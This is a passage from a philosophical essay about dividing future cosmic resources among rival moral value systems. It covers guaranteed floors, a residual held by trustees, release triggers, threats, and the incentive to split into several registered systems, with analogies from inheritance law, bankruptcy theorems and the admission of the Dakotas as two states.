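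People might also prefer to make a deal with a smaller group. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as a good that all 10 billion people share. A deal with everybody would include only ten times as many people as a deal with a billion fellow nationalists, so the nationalist would find the smaller deal ten times better. If nobody has any values in common, there is no shared good to fund. People could also agree on something that outsiders think is worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

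### Values about what others do

Some value systems are hard to satisfy because they concern what happens on other people's shares. Suppose the adherents of a fifth system, E, want to end suffering everywhere and have a floor of one point. They can prevent suffering in their own galaxies, but they don't control the other 99% of all resources.

A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raises the similar problem that no future can please both someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering and someone who sees a world run entirely by AI as a kind of torture. The author replies that people with the first view usually care about the whole universe, so they would focus on distant resources. But others will control most of those resources too, so this only moves the conflict. The author admits having no good answer for a value system that counts any suffering on Earth as a failure, but thinks such systems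 are rare.

Disputes over holy places are more common. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Giving both groups more galaxies wouldn't settle the dispute, because they care about the same site.

E's adherents could still trade part of their floor for changes elsewhere. If the other systems' adherents would lose 0.5% of their 99 points by preventing suffering, E's adherents could compensate them with just under half a point. E's one point can cover a loss of up to about 1%, but a 5% loss would require almost five points. So a small floor may be enough for E if the others are nearly indifferent to causing suffering, but not if they gain a lot from it.

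When value systems have opposite aims, their shares can cancel out entirely. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, the donor Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people harms them, even if they turn out to be happy. Her best option under utilitarianism is to fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, and under anti-natalism it is to fund a contraception programme that would lead to two fewer. If she splits her money equally between the two programmes, the net effect on births is zero. Malaria bed nets would do some good by either theory's standards, but each theory ranks its own programme higher.

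If f, c and m are the fractions she spends on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the utilitarian score is 10f − 10c + 3m and the anti-natalist score is −10f + 10c + 3m. In the table, each theory controls half the money, and the utilitarian score is listed before the anti-natalist score.

| | Anti-natalist half buys contraception | Anti-natalist half buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian half buys fertility treatment** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
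| **Utilitarian half buys nets** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each theory scores higher by funding its own programme, whatever the other half does. Both therefore end up with nothing, although both could have scored 3. A binding contract to spend everything on nets solves the problem and is also the Nash bargaining solution.

This deal depends on equal shares. If the utilitarian side controlled two-thirds of the money, it would score 3.3 without any agreement and would refuse to spend everything on nets. The two sides could still agree to spend the anti-natalist third and a matching third from the utilitarian side on nets, and each would gain 2 compared with no agreement.

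Floors in separate galaxies wouldn't cancel out in quite this way. An anti-natalist system could leave its own galaxies empty, but it couldn't prevent births in A's galaxies. A 1% floor would therefore give it about 1% of what it wants, as it would any other linear system, unless it could persuade or pay A's adherents to create fewer people.

### Threats and limits on use

If E pays other systems not to cause suffering, this also gives them a reason to threaten to cause it. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for something he doesn't value. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he is probably worse off than if Alice had never existed.

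A permanent floor could make threats easier, because nobody can take it away as a punishment. Even D's smallest floor, 0.2% of 10²⁰ stars, would let its holder threaten enormous suffering. Forethought also warns that agreements on shared goods could help someone threaten a whole group at once, by revealing something that all its members would hate.

The harm that threats could do depends on how much bad outcomes weigh against good ones. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that bads like suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods like happiness. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and 99% to create good outcomes, and a unit of resources can produce equal amounts of suffering or happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the universe keeps 99 − 10 = 89% of its potential value. It keeps 95% if suffering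 counts four times as much, and none if suffering counts 99 times as much. Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because people with strong moral concerns may lose most of their resources to extortion.

Shulman and Bostrom think measures to reduce the capacity for producing extreme suffering should be part of any consensus policy, even if they disadvantage humans somewhat. Humans can live well without creating beings whose lives are superhumanly bad, and people with many different moral views want to prevent such lives. Before handing out any floors, the founder could therefore prohibit using them to create such beings.

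Suppose such a rule would prevent every threat of this kind but make all floors and later shares 1% less useful. On the figures above, if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the rule is worthwhile if there is more than about a 9% chance that people would otherwise use 1% of resources to carry out threats. If suffering counts four times as much, the chance has to be more than 20%. A rule that was harder to enforce would need to cause a smaller loss of usefulness or address a greater danger.

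Enforcement would also make the floors less independent, because someone would have to inspect each one. The inspectors might be able to make threats themselves. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system capable of reliably preventing threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides.

Some adherents would want further limits. *Stratified Utopia* suggests *firewalls* that stop information from reaching people in the inner regions, so that distant civilisations can't manipulate them or make ordinary life seem trivial. Those people might then never learn that others live much longer or happier lives. *Stratified Utopia* proposes offering them a better life elsewhere after they die, if they would have wanted it on reflection. B's adherents might disagree about whether they want this protection, so the founder could make firewalls optional for them.

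A broad power to restrict floors could easily become a way to take them away. Forethought warns that a majority might ban things that it doesn't particularly value but a minority values highly. If anti-natalists could ban whatever they regarded as harmful, they would ban A's plan to create as many happy people as possible, and A's floor would become almost worthless. The founder could limit the ban to harm caused solely to pressure others. This would protect A, whose adherents want to create people whether or not anyone objects. But it would be hard to enforce against someone who had learned to value cruelty for its own sake, or could convincingly pretend to, so the ban on creating extremely bad lives would have to apply whatever the motive.

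## Setting the terms on which the residual is held and released

The floors use up 20 of the 100 points, and the trustees hold the other 80. Before they take charge of them, the founder has to write down:

- what the trust is for;
- what triggers a release;
- who gets what when a release happens, and whether floors count towards it;
- what happens if the trigger never comes;
- what value systems recognised late can claim.

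She should settle all these terms early because, as Forethought points out, the same procedure can give very different results depending on when people use it.

### What the trust is for

Forethought distinguishes a procedure that gives everyone what they want from one that combines everyone's best guesses about what is right. If trustees followed the first, they would negotiate, and B's many adherents would carry great weight. Under the second, they would be trying to find out what is right, and B's popularity would be at most weak evidence that B is right.

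The second purpose fits better with holding anything back, since a founder who only wanted to satisfy living people could ask them now.

The purpose also determines what the trustees may spend. They have to defend the residual, and they probably have to pay for the inquiry. An example from Lloyd suggests that rival value systems could agree on a budget for the inquiry. Two theories each have 50% credence. Their representatives can agree on a compromise that scores 900 by both theories, or the decision-maker can pay an infallible oracle to reveal which theory is true, and the outcome then scores 1,000 minus the fee by that theory. Each representative is certain that the oracle will name their own theory, so both prefer the oracle at any fee below 100. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same limit.

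Real adherents may be less willing to accept the oracle's answer once they have heard it. Forethought expects some people to reflect only in ways that cannot overturn their starting beliefs, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Before any results come in, the founder should therefore get each system's adherents to agree to the method of inquiry and to be bound by it.

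### What triggers a release

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for releasing the residual, because nobody has to judge whether it has arrived and no minority can delay it. But the date may come before people have learned anything, or long after they have stopped learning.

An agreement trigger releases the residual once enough people share a view. They may never do so, and even apparent agreement can be misleading. Forethought observes that people with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. A trigger based on a survey about health and wealth could therefore release the residual long before people agreed on how to use it.

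The required majority also affects who can block a release. Suppose it is 75%. If votes follow headcount, either B or C can block a release alone. If votes follow the founder's original credences, either A or B can do so alone. If each system has one vote, two systems must vote together to block a release.

The residual could be released once a test of moral progress showed that people had become wiser, but it is hard to write such a test without assuming which moral views are right. Many people think moral views have improved over the last few centuries. Forethought replies that modern people naturally prefer modern values, and that liberal views may have spread for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as which countries industrialised first. Adherents of rival value systems would judge the same century differently, and by some standards there has been decline. If American women had gone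 on having at least four children each, the United States would have more than a billion people today, and a total utilitarian could count the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss.

The founder could make release depend on the inquiry's progress instead of its conclusions. Several teams could start from different value systems and report their credences at intervals. The trustees would release the residual once another century of work seemed likely to teach them too little to justify the risk of losing the residual in that time. This doesn't require consensus, since credences can settle at 80/10/10/0 as well as at 100/0/0/0. But credences also stop changing when people stop thinking, so the teams would need outsiders to challenge them.

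### What happens if the trigger never comes

Any trigger except a date needs a default, and a badly chosen default can stop the trigger from ever being met. Suppose a release requires everyone's consent, and the trustees divide the residual equally if they haven't all agreed after 1,000 years. By then the credences in A, B, C and D are 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%. A release in proportion to credence would give B and C 8 points each and D nothing, while the default would give each of them 20, so all three would refuse consent and wait for the default.

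Falling back on the founder's original credences has the same fault. B would get 24 points by waiting, C 12 and D 4. Holding the residual indefinitely suits anyone who expects to do badly from its release, including trustees who want to keep their positions.

The safest default is to divide the residual in proportion to the credences held at the deadline. Blocking an agreement then only delays the division. Delay can still help adherents who hope opinion will shift their way, but at least they have to persuade others.

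Releasing the residual in stages reduces the damage from choosing the wrong moment. If the trustees start with 80 points and hand out half of what they hold at each of four dates, they release 40, 20, 10 and then 5 points, and still hold 5. Each release is divided according to the credences held at the time, so a mistake at the first date affects only half the residual. But whoever receives most of the first 40 points may then be strong enough to take the other 40.

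### How to divide it

The founder could tell the trustees to give the whole residual to the system with the highest credence, or to divide it in proportion to credence. If she cares only about the correct system's expected share, she should choose the first option, for the same reason that it was better than proportional division at the start.

But winner-takes-all creates a much stronger temptation to corrupt the inquiry. If A and one rival are nearly level, raising A's credence from 49% to 51% would gain its adherents all 80 points, compared with 1.6 under proportional division. A founder who isn't confident she can protect the inquiry therefore has a strong reason to choose proportional division, even if it somewhat lowers the expected share.

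### Whether floors count towards the final share

The additive rule treats a floor as a bonus, and the advance rule treats it as a first instalment.

Suppose all four floors are 5 points and the later credences are 80%, 10%, 10% and 0%. Under the additive calculation, A gets 5 + 0.8 × 80 = 69 points, B and C each get 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 13, and D keeps its 5.

Under the advance rule, the trustees first add the floors back to the residual, which makes 100 points. By credence, A is owed 80, B and C 10 each, and D nothing. D may keep its 5-point floor, so only 95 points are left for the others. The trustees divide these in the ratio 80:10:10, which gives A 76 points and B and C 9.5 each. Since each of the three already has 5, A receives 71 from the residual and B and C receive 4.5 each.

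| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later credence | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Total under the additive rule | 69 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| Total under the advance rule | 76 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

The advance rule moves 7 points to A, half from B and half from C. In general, the additive rule favours a system whose share of the floor pool is larger than its later credence. B has a quarter of the pool but only 10% credence, so it does better under the additive rule. If floors had matched credence from the start and credences had never changed, the two rules would give the same results.

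On these numbers the advance rule looks better. The correct system's expected share is 62.7%, compared with 57.8% under the additive rule. If B and C need no more than 9.5 points each, they lose nothing that matters to them. The advance rule should also make the original argument over floors less bitter. Under the additive rule, an extra point of floor is an extra point for good. Under the advance rule, it adds to a system's final total only if the system later turns out to be owed less than its floor, which is the case the insurance was for. (It also changes what a system can gain by splitting.)

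The additive rule has its own advantages. Nobody has to work out how much a floor handed over centuries ago should count for today, and the rule rewards adherents of small systems for making their case. Under the advance rule, D ends up with 5 points whether its later credence is zero or 4%, so its adherents have little reason to take part in the inquiry unless they hope to pass 5%. Under the additive rule, a credence of 4% would bring them another 3.2 points.

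### How inheritance law handles the same choice

Families face both halves of this problem, because parents may want to favour one child and may already have given some children money. Some countries have *forced heirship*, which reserves part of an estate for the children whatever the will says. In France, for example, three children are each entitled to a quarter of the estate, and the parent can leave only the last quarter freely. By contrast, *ARTICLE II*, Massachusetts's law on intestacy and wills, lets people use a will to exclude an heir even from property that the will doesn't otherwise dispose of.

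A floor, like the reserved quarter, is beyond the control of whoever makes the final allocation. But French law reserves most of the estate for a family of three, while the founder reserves a fifth and leaves the rest open.

The advance rule closely resembles *hotchpot*, a common-law method for counting earlier gifts when someone dies without a will. An official comment reprinted in *SECTION 2-107. KINDRED OF HALF BLOOD. Uniform Probate Code* (2015) gives the example of a man who advanced $50,000 to one of his three children and $10,000 to another, then died leaving $190,000. Adding the advances back to the estate makes $250,000. The man also left a widow, but if the three children were the only heirs, each would be entitled to about $83,300. The estate would then pay about $33,300 to the first child, $73,300 to the second and $83,300 to the third.

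A child whose advance is larger than an equal share traditionally keeps it and drops out of the calculation, as D does. *Descent and Distribution*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, distinguishes advances, which belong to inheritance law, from debts the heir owed the dead person. Setting such a debt against the heir's share is a way of collecting it. If D's floor were a loan, D would owe the others 5 points, and the floor would guarantee nothing.

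Legal systems have also had to decide which gifts count. In the American example, the father had put in writing that both gifts were advances. According to HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, a guide from the British tax authority, the rule in England and Wales covered gifts made to children, but not grandchildren, as an advancement or on marriage. It applied only to deaths before 1996. The founder would similarly need to specify which transfers count and against whose share. If B gives C a galaxy in return for a favour, the terms should make clear whether it counts against B's final share or C's.

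### When credences change

Dividing the residual by later credences fits well with Lloyd's property rights theory, but permanent floors do not. He argues that the "dead hand" of past credences should not govern a decision-maker. At each decision, she should work out what the theories' representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence, and act on that. By this standard, it is a mistake to leave D with 5 points after its credence has fallen to zero.

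The principle also affects contracts. In one of Lloyd's examples, the representatives of two theories have equal shares of 100 units now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. The first representative considers the second's plans for the later units disastrous, so it spends its 50 units today on what the second wants. In return, the second promises to spend about 25 of its 50 later units on what the first wants. If the later units arrive, honouring the contract would put about 75 of the 100 to the first's preferred use. Lloyd instead recalculates the bargain as if everyone had known that the units were coming, which lowers the figure to about 55.

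This would be a poor way to run an insurance company. A policyholder pays a small premium because the fire is unlikely, and an insurer that recalculated the terms after the fire would leave the policyholder short. Lloyd's bargains take place in one person's head, where nobody has relied on a promise. The adherents of B and C are real people who might give up something today in return for a floor or for a claim on the residual, and they wouldn't do so if the trustees could revise the deal later. Lloyd's principle is therefore a good guide for the part of the residual that nobody has been promised, and the case for permanent floors has to rest on insurance and on keeping promises. (Kaczmarek and colleagues, in their later version of the theory, don't give a rule for changing credences.)

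A commenter in a forum discussion of Lloyd's paper also objects that if shares always follow current credence, theories that save their resources will lose part of their savings to theories that spend. Suppose three theories start with credences and resources of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first saves while the second spends, until the three hold 60%, 20% and 20% of what is left. If credences haven't changed, reassigning resources by credence moves 20 percentage points from the saver to the spender. A theory could even run up debts and pass part of them on to the others.

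The commenter suggests some repairs but expects all of them to have odd consequences. One multiplies each theory's holdings by the proportional change in its credence, then rescales the total to 100%. Another adds the change in each theory's credence, in percentage points, to its holdings. If the first theory's credence now rises from 40% to 60% and the second's falls from 40% to 20%, the results are as follows.

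| | Saver | Spender | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the change | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Reassigned by current credence | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 75% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Change added | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Reassigning by credence gives the saver nothing for having become much more credible. Multiplying takes resources from the third theory, although its credence hasn't changed. Adding leaves the spender with nothing, although it still has 20% credence. The commenter wants to avoid the last two results and suggests averaging multiplying and adding, with a limit to prevent debts. But here the average would still cut the third theory's share to 18.3%. The remaining suggestion is to let the theories' representatives vote on a rule in advance, as if they didn't know how much credence or wealth their own theory had.

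Lloyd answers other comments in the discussion but doesn't appear to have answered this one. In his own examples, new resources arrive at each date, so one possible reply is that the decision-maker could divide only the new resources by current credence and leave each theory's savings untouched. But as the commenter anticipated, a theory that had lost almost all its support would then keep everything it had gained while people believed in it.

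The scheme avoids most of the problem because nobody reassigns floors and the trustees hold the residual in common, but the advance rule can bring the problem back. Suppose B uses 4 of its 5 points before the release, while the other systems keep theirs intact. If the trustees count only what each system still holds, the total is 96 points. D keeps 5, and the other 91 are divided 80:10:10, so A ends up with 72.8 and B and C with 9.1 each. Including the 4 points it has already used, B has had 13.1, compared with 9.1 for C. The trustees can prevent this by counting every floor at its original 5 points, whatever its holder has done with it since.

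### Value systems recognised late

Some value systems that deserve a share don't exist yet. Forethought expects people with advanced technology to change themselves in many ways, and some of the resulting minds may care about things that nobody values now. Other interests may go unrecognised because no one speaks for them. Many past reforms happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never would. The terms should therefore let outsiders apply for a share on behalf of beings who can't apply themselves.

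A latecomer could receive a floor out of the residual, a share of the residual without a floor, or nothing. Giving it nothing would penalize it for arriving late. If every newcomer received a full floor of 5 points, 16 of them would use up the residual. A fixed reserve, such as 10 points for the next two systems, limits how much newcomers receive but only postpones deciding what the third one gets.

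Whether a newcomer receives a floor matters much less under the advance rule. Suppose a new system, N, joins before the release, and the later credences are 60% for A, 10% each for B and C, 0% for D and 20% for N. Under the additive rule, N ends up with 20 points if it received a floor of 5 and 16 if it didn't. Under the advance rule, it gets 19 either way, because a floor would count towards its final share. A late floor then matters only to a newcomer that turns out to have little credence or that needs resources before the release.

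Once the trustees have released everything, a newcomer has no one to claim from, which is another reason to release in stages. The 5 points left after four halvings would be enough for one more floor.

### How the arrangement fails

One danger is that floor-holders grow strong enough to take the residual. Each starts with 5 points against the trust's 80. If the trustees leave their resources idle while one floor-holder's industry keeps doubling, it will match the trust after four doublings. All four floor-holders together would match it after two. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Forethought notes that people who care more about the distant future tend to save more, so their wealth can outgrow everyone else's without persuasion or force. Those people's aims may still be selfish or mistaken.

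The trustees should therefore publish regular estimates of how strong each floor-holder and each likely alliance is compared with the trust. A reasonable point for alarm would be when one of them reaches a quarter of the trust's strength, since it would then need to double only twice to match the trust. Other early warning signs are a floor-holder buying or leasing its neighbours' floors, turning inspectors away, or signing contracts about resources that the trustees still hold. The trust could build up its own defences in response, but this would make the trustees more dangerous if they ever decided to keep the residual for themselves.

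A party could also influence the inquiry that decides who gets the residual. Pressure can change sincere beliefs as well as public statements. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A rich floor-holder could apply similar pressure through jobs and schools, or through AI advisers trained to favour its views.

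Honest credences shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If outsiders can reliably forecast that A's credence will be higher in ten years, the inquiry is either ignoring evidence or being influenced by something other than evidence. The trustees could pay independent forecasters to look for such trends. They could also compare people's public statements with their secret ballots, and check whether teams' answers depend on who funds them. None of these checks would reveal an influence so old and widespread that every team had grown up with it.

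The third danger is that a minority blocks the release. B and C may be well placed to do this, because their floors could already give them most of what they want. If C's 5 points satisfy it, its adherents lose almost nothing from delay, while A is waiting for at least 64 points. C could demand a large part of those points in exchange for its vote. The forum commenter discusses a similar kind of extortion and suggests that the side making the threat shouldn't receive much more than it would lose by giving way. Under that limit, C would receive almost nothing, because it would lose almost nothing by voting for the release.

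Early signs of blocking are objections that change each time someone addresses them, and votes against terms that a system's own representatives had earlier called acceptable. Consistent bloc voting may be another sign, since Forethought notes that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to their group. The founder can weaken all these tactics by adding a final date to whatever other trigger she chooses. If the residual is still held on that date, it is divided according to credences at that time. C could then still delay A's 64 points, but could no longer threaten to withhold them forever.

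## Deciding what counts as one value system and preventing splitting

So far the register has held four or five value systems, and nobody has had to apply for a place on it. Once a place guarantees a permanent minimum share, many groups will apply. The founder will then need rules for deciding which groups to admit and whether two applicants represent the same value system.

### Tests for getting onto the register

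The founder could use any of five tests, each of which would shut out somebody she might want to include.

| Test | What an applicant must show | Who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Its aims give consistent directions for using a floor | Many everyday moral outlooks and some religions |
| Real adherents | A minimum number of people sincerely hold it | Abandoned views, views nobody has thought of yet, and perhaps D |
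| Minimum credence | The founder or her panel thinks it likely enough to be correct | Any tradition that the judges find implausible |
| Distinctness | It would use a floor differently from every system already listed | Copies, but also traditions with different beliefs and the same wishes |
| No aim of harming others | Its adherents don't want others to suffer for its own sake | Cruel systems, and perhaps some that value punishment |

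The stricter the coherence test, the more it excludes. Lloyd defines a moral theory as a maximally consistent set of claims about moral facts, which amounts to a complete account of morality. That definition works for an idealised reasoner, but almost nobody holds such a theory, and two of C's adherents who disagreed about a single festival would hold different ones. The framework in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is less strict and also allows partially specified theories and single considerations, such as whether killing is as bad as letting die. A register need only require a system to be coherent enough for its representatives to explain what they would do with a floor.

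The adherents test keeps out newly invented systems that have no following. It does less to prevent splitting, because a large system's adherents can divide themselves among several entries. If the minimum is 1% of all adherents, D just qualifies, but A can split into five systems, C into 34 and B into 60. A minimum credence has the same weakness. If it is set at 5%, D again just qualifies, but A can split into ten systems.

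The harm test has to be narrow for the same reason that the limits on how floors are used have to be. If each system's critics could decide what counts as harm, hardly any system would pass.

Only the distinctness test is aimed directly at splitting, and it is the hardest to write.

### When two theories are really one

The difficulty arises even when nobody is trying to cheat. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call it the problem of *theory individuation*, and they raise it against the rule of following one's favourite theory, the one in which one has most credence. Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a utilitarian theory that requires her to kill and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so the rule tells her to kill. She then learns that her utilitarian theory comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each of them 30%. Both versions still require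 her to kill, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, so the rule tells her not to.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the favourite-theory rule, proposed that two theories are versions of the same one only if the decision-maker is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this test divides theories too finely, and give an example similar to Lloyd's case of 98 agreeing theories overruled by a single one. Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she is unsure exactly how much more. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions, which differ only in rare cases. Under the test, these are still 98 separate theories, so utilitarianism, with the other 2%, becomes her favourite.

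On a register with equal floors, the same test would have the opposite effect. Prioritarianism would get 98 floors and utilitarianism one.

Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories that can be compared on a common scale of what is at stake, and following the group with the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if Tracy's 98 versions can't be compared with one another, this rule still selects utilitarianism. Another approach is to add up the credence behind each option instead of counting theories. Sophie then has 60% credence in favor of killing, however many versions of utilitarianism she knows about. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this solves the counting problem but reject the rule because it ignores how much is at stake.

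The founder could borrow the idea by comparing what applicants would do with a floor. If two groups of A's adherents would fill their galaxies with the same happy minds, she would count them as one system, even if they disagree about other things. If each group would see almost no value in the other's galaxies, as in Forethought's example of two classical utilitarians, they have a good claim to count as two. But applicants describe their plans before they receive anything, so they can make the plans differ on purpose.

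How moral theories are divided up can also reverse a vote. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple AI agents to act on several moral theories at once. One agent they discuss can divert a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one bystander. It has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours diverting the trolley, and 40% in deontology, which judges actions by rules and here favours doing nothing. In one version of their voting system, each theory has a budget equal to its credence, and its vote is the square root of the amount used. Utilitarianism gets √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so diverting wins with 55% of the vote.

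Now suppose the designer discovers two forms of deontology and gives each 20%. Both favor doing nothing about the trolley, and together they cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, so doing nothing wins with 54% of the vote.

Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. The two forms of deontology then have weights of 0.2 each, which add up to the 0.4 they had as one theory. This works as long as the variants recommend the same option in the case at hand.

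The square root rewards splitting because it gives small theories more than their proportional share, which is also why a founder might choose it. Floors proportional to the square root of credence would be 7.6 points for A, 5.9 for B, 4.2 for C and 2.4 for D, close to the half-equal, half-credence mixture. But if A registered as four equal parts, its total would rise to 11 points.

### What splitting pays

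Equal floors reward splitting even more. If A registers as four systems, the 20-point pool is divided among seven entries at about 2.9 points each, and A's adherents hold four of them.

| Who splits into four | A's total | Total for each other system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Everyone except A | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Everyone | 5 | 5 |

A value system whose adherents want more resources does better by splitting, whatever the other systems do. If they all split, none of them gains, and the founder has 16 entries to supervise.

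Systems that saturate have less reason to join in the splitting. If B, C and D need one point each, A can register as up to 17 systems and still leave them enough. With 17 entries, A gets 17 points and the others get one each, which is the division that expected choiceworthiness recommended. But A's adherents have no reason to stop there. With 37 entries, they would get 18.5 points, and the others would each get half of what they need.

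Charging a fee for each entry helps less than it seems. Suppose the fee is an eighth of a point and all four systems value points linearly. Each then has a reason to keep adding entries until it has 30. The 120 fees total 15 points, leaving each system with 1.25 points instead of 5. If the founder doubles the fee, each system stops at 15 entries, but the fees still total 15 points. She could add the fees to the residual to avoid wasting them, but each system would still lose most of its guaranteed minimum.

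She could instead fix each floor at 5% of all resources and let the pool grow. If A split into four systems, its floors would then total 20 points, and no one else's would shrink. The extra 15 points would come out of the residual, which would fall from 80 points to 65. With twenty entries, there would be no residual. The other floor-holders would have less reason to object than under a fixed pool, since part of the loss would fall on systems that nobody has recognised yet.

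No positive minimum can be guaranteed if anyone can register. Suppose the founder promises every entry at least a fraction b of all resources. If one system registers as more than 1/b entries, their guaranteed shares add up to more than all the resources there are. A minimum of one thousandth can't be met with 1,001 entries. A system can also gain by splitting long before the promise becomes impossible to keep. If its share is s, it gains once it can register as more than s/b entries. For example, A's adherents would trade a single minimum of 10 points for eleven minimums of one point each.

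### States that became two

The United States Senate gives every state two seats whatever its population, which creates the same incentive to split as equal floors do. In 1889, Congress admitted Dakota Territory as two states, North Dakota and South Dakota. Together they had a little over half a million people, compared with about six million in New York, and they got four senators instead of the two they would have had as one state.

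Congress agreed to admit Dakota as two states in large part because of the Senate seats. Dakota voted Republican, so Democrats had resisted admitting it or had wanted it to enter as a single state. They gave way after Republicans won the 1888 elections and were about to control Congress anyway. The political scientists Charles Stewart and Barry Weingast argue that Republicans used the admission of thinly populated western states to hold on to the Senate.

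The Dakotans also had their own reasons to split, and people in the south had campaigned for separation for years. The main settlements in the two halves were far apart, the railways mostly ran east to west, and southerners resented the move of the territorial capital from Yankton to Bismarck in 1883. These local differences explain much of why Dakotans asked for two states, and the extra seats help explain why Congress agreed. Because the Dakotans had these reasons, a test of sincerity would not have stopped them.

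When the great powers were planning the United Nations in 1944, the Soviet Union asked for separate membership for all sixteen of its republics because it expected to be outvoted. It settled for three seats, one each for itself, Ukraine and Belarus, and for decades the three voted together. But Ukraine and Belarus are now independent countries. A member admitted to add votes for another can later become a real member with its own interests, and removing it would then be unjust.

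Some groups don't split even when they would gain from it. When the United States annexed Texas in 1845, Congress allowed up to four more states to be formed from it. Five states would have ten senators instead of two, but Texans have never divided the state. C's adherents might likewise choose not to divide their tradition on paper.

### Why proportional floors are the exception

Economists have studied splitting in a similar problem, dividing a bankrupt firm's money among creditors when there isn't enough to pay them all. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, points out that a bank could divide its claim among its subsidiaries, while a married couple could present themselves as one creditor. Under a rule based on the Talmud, four creditors with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 would share an estate of 400 as 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor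 posed as two creditors with claims of 200 each, they would get 87.5 each, or 175 in total instead of 125.

De Frutos proves that division in proportion to claims is the only rule that never rewards splitting or merging. The running example, with credences as the claims, shows why. We can cut each system into pieces of 5% credence, so that A has ten pieces, B six, C three and D one. The 20 pieces have equal claims, so each gets one point of the 20-point pool. (Equal treatment needn't be a separate assumption, since de Frutos shows that it follows from immunity to splitting and merging.) If cutting and rejoining can't change any system's total, the original systems must also get 10, 6, 3 and 1 points. For credences that don't divide evenly, the proof uses smaller and smaller pieces.

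Barry O'Neill proved a version of this in 1982, and Youngsub Chun improved it in 1988. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (2005), Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai compare the results and weaken the conditions again. All four versions require the rule to hand out exactly the amount available and to be immune to splitting and merging, but they differ in their other assumptions.

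| Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| O'Neill | Names don't matter; small changes in claims don't always cause jumps in awards; adding someone with no claim doesn't affect the others |
| Chun | The first two of O'Neill's conditions |
| De Frutos | No award is negative |
| Ju and colleagues | Awards can't swing without limit in both directions; immunity need only cover pairs of claimants |

Ju and colleagues also need only three potential claimants, while the earlier proofs assume an unlimited supply.

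A founder who wants only to prevent splitting has more rules to choose from. De Frutos shows that, among rules that treat equal claims equally, change smoothly and apply consistently to smaller groups, no system gains by splitting if each extra unit of claim adds at least as much to its award as the one before. One such rule gives every system the same loss, except that none can lose more than it claimed. If systems A, B, C and D claim 50, 30, 15 and 5 points from a pool of 20, A and B each lose 30, C and D lose their whole claims, and A gets all 20 points. If A split into two claims of 25, its total would fall to 10 and B would get the other 10. But a rule of this kind never gives small systems more than their proportional share, and here three of the four get nothing.

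The reverse holds for rules that favour small claims. Dividing equally, but giving nobody more than they claim, discourages merging and rewards splitting. *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* finds that only this rule meets both a strong form of immunity to merging and one further condition.

A proportional rule can combine credence with other measures, such as headcount. The results of Ju and colleagues also cover these rules, as long as a fixed fraction of the pool is divided in proportion to each measure. Dividing half the pool by credence and half by headcount gives A 5.5 points, B 9, C 4.9 and D 0.6. A system that splits also divides its credence and adherents among the new systems, so its total stays the same. Splitting can raise a system's total when part of the pool is divided equally. If half were divided equally and half by credence, A could raise its floor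 from 7.5 points to 10.7 by registering as four systems.

These theorems assume that anyone can register and that the rule depends only on names and the sizes of claims. They no longer apply if the founder closes the register or examines what each entry stands for.

### Whether a longer list raises credence

Credence floors resist splitting only if the founder's total credence in A stays at 50% when she sees four versions of it on the list. But people often give a category a higher total probability when it is divided into parts, which psychologists call the *unpacking effect*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

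Expertise offers only partial protection. In earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people judged lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left major causes off the list, people gave too little extra probability to "all other problems", and professional mechanics made the same mistake. People using a register of value systems could likewise give too little weight to those that aren't on it yet.

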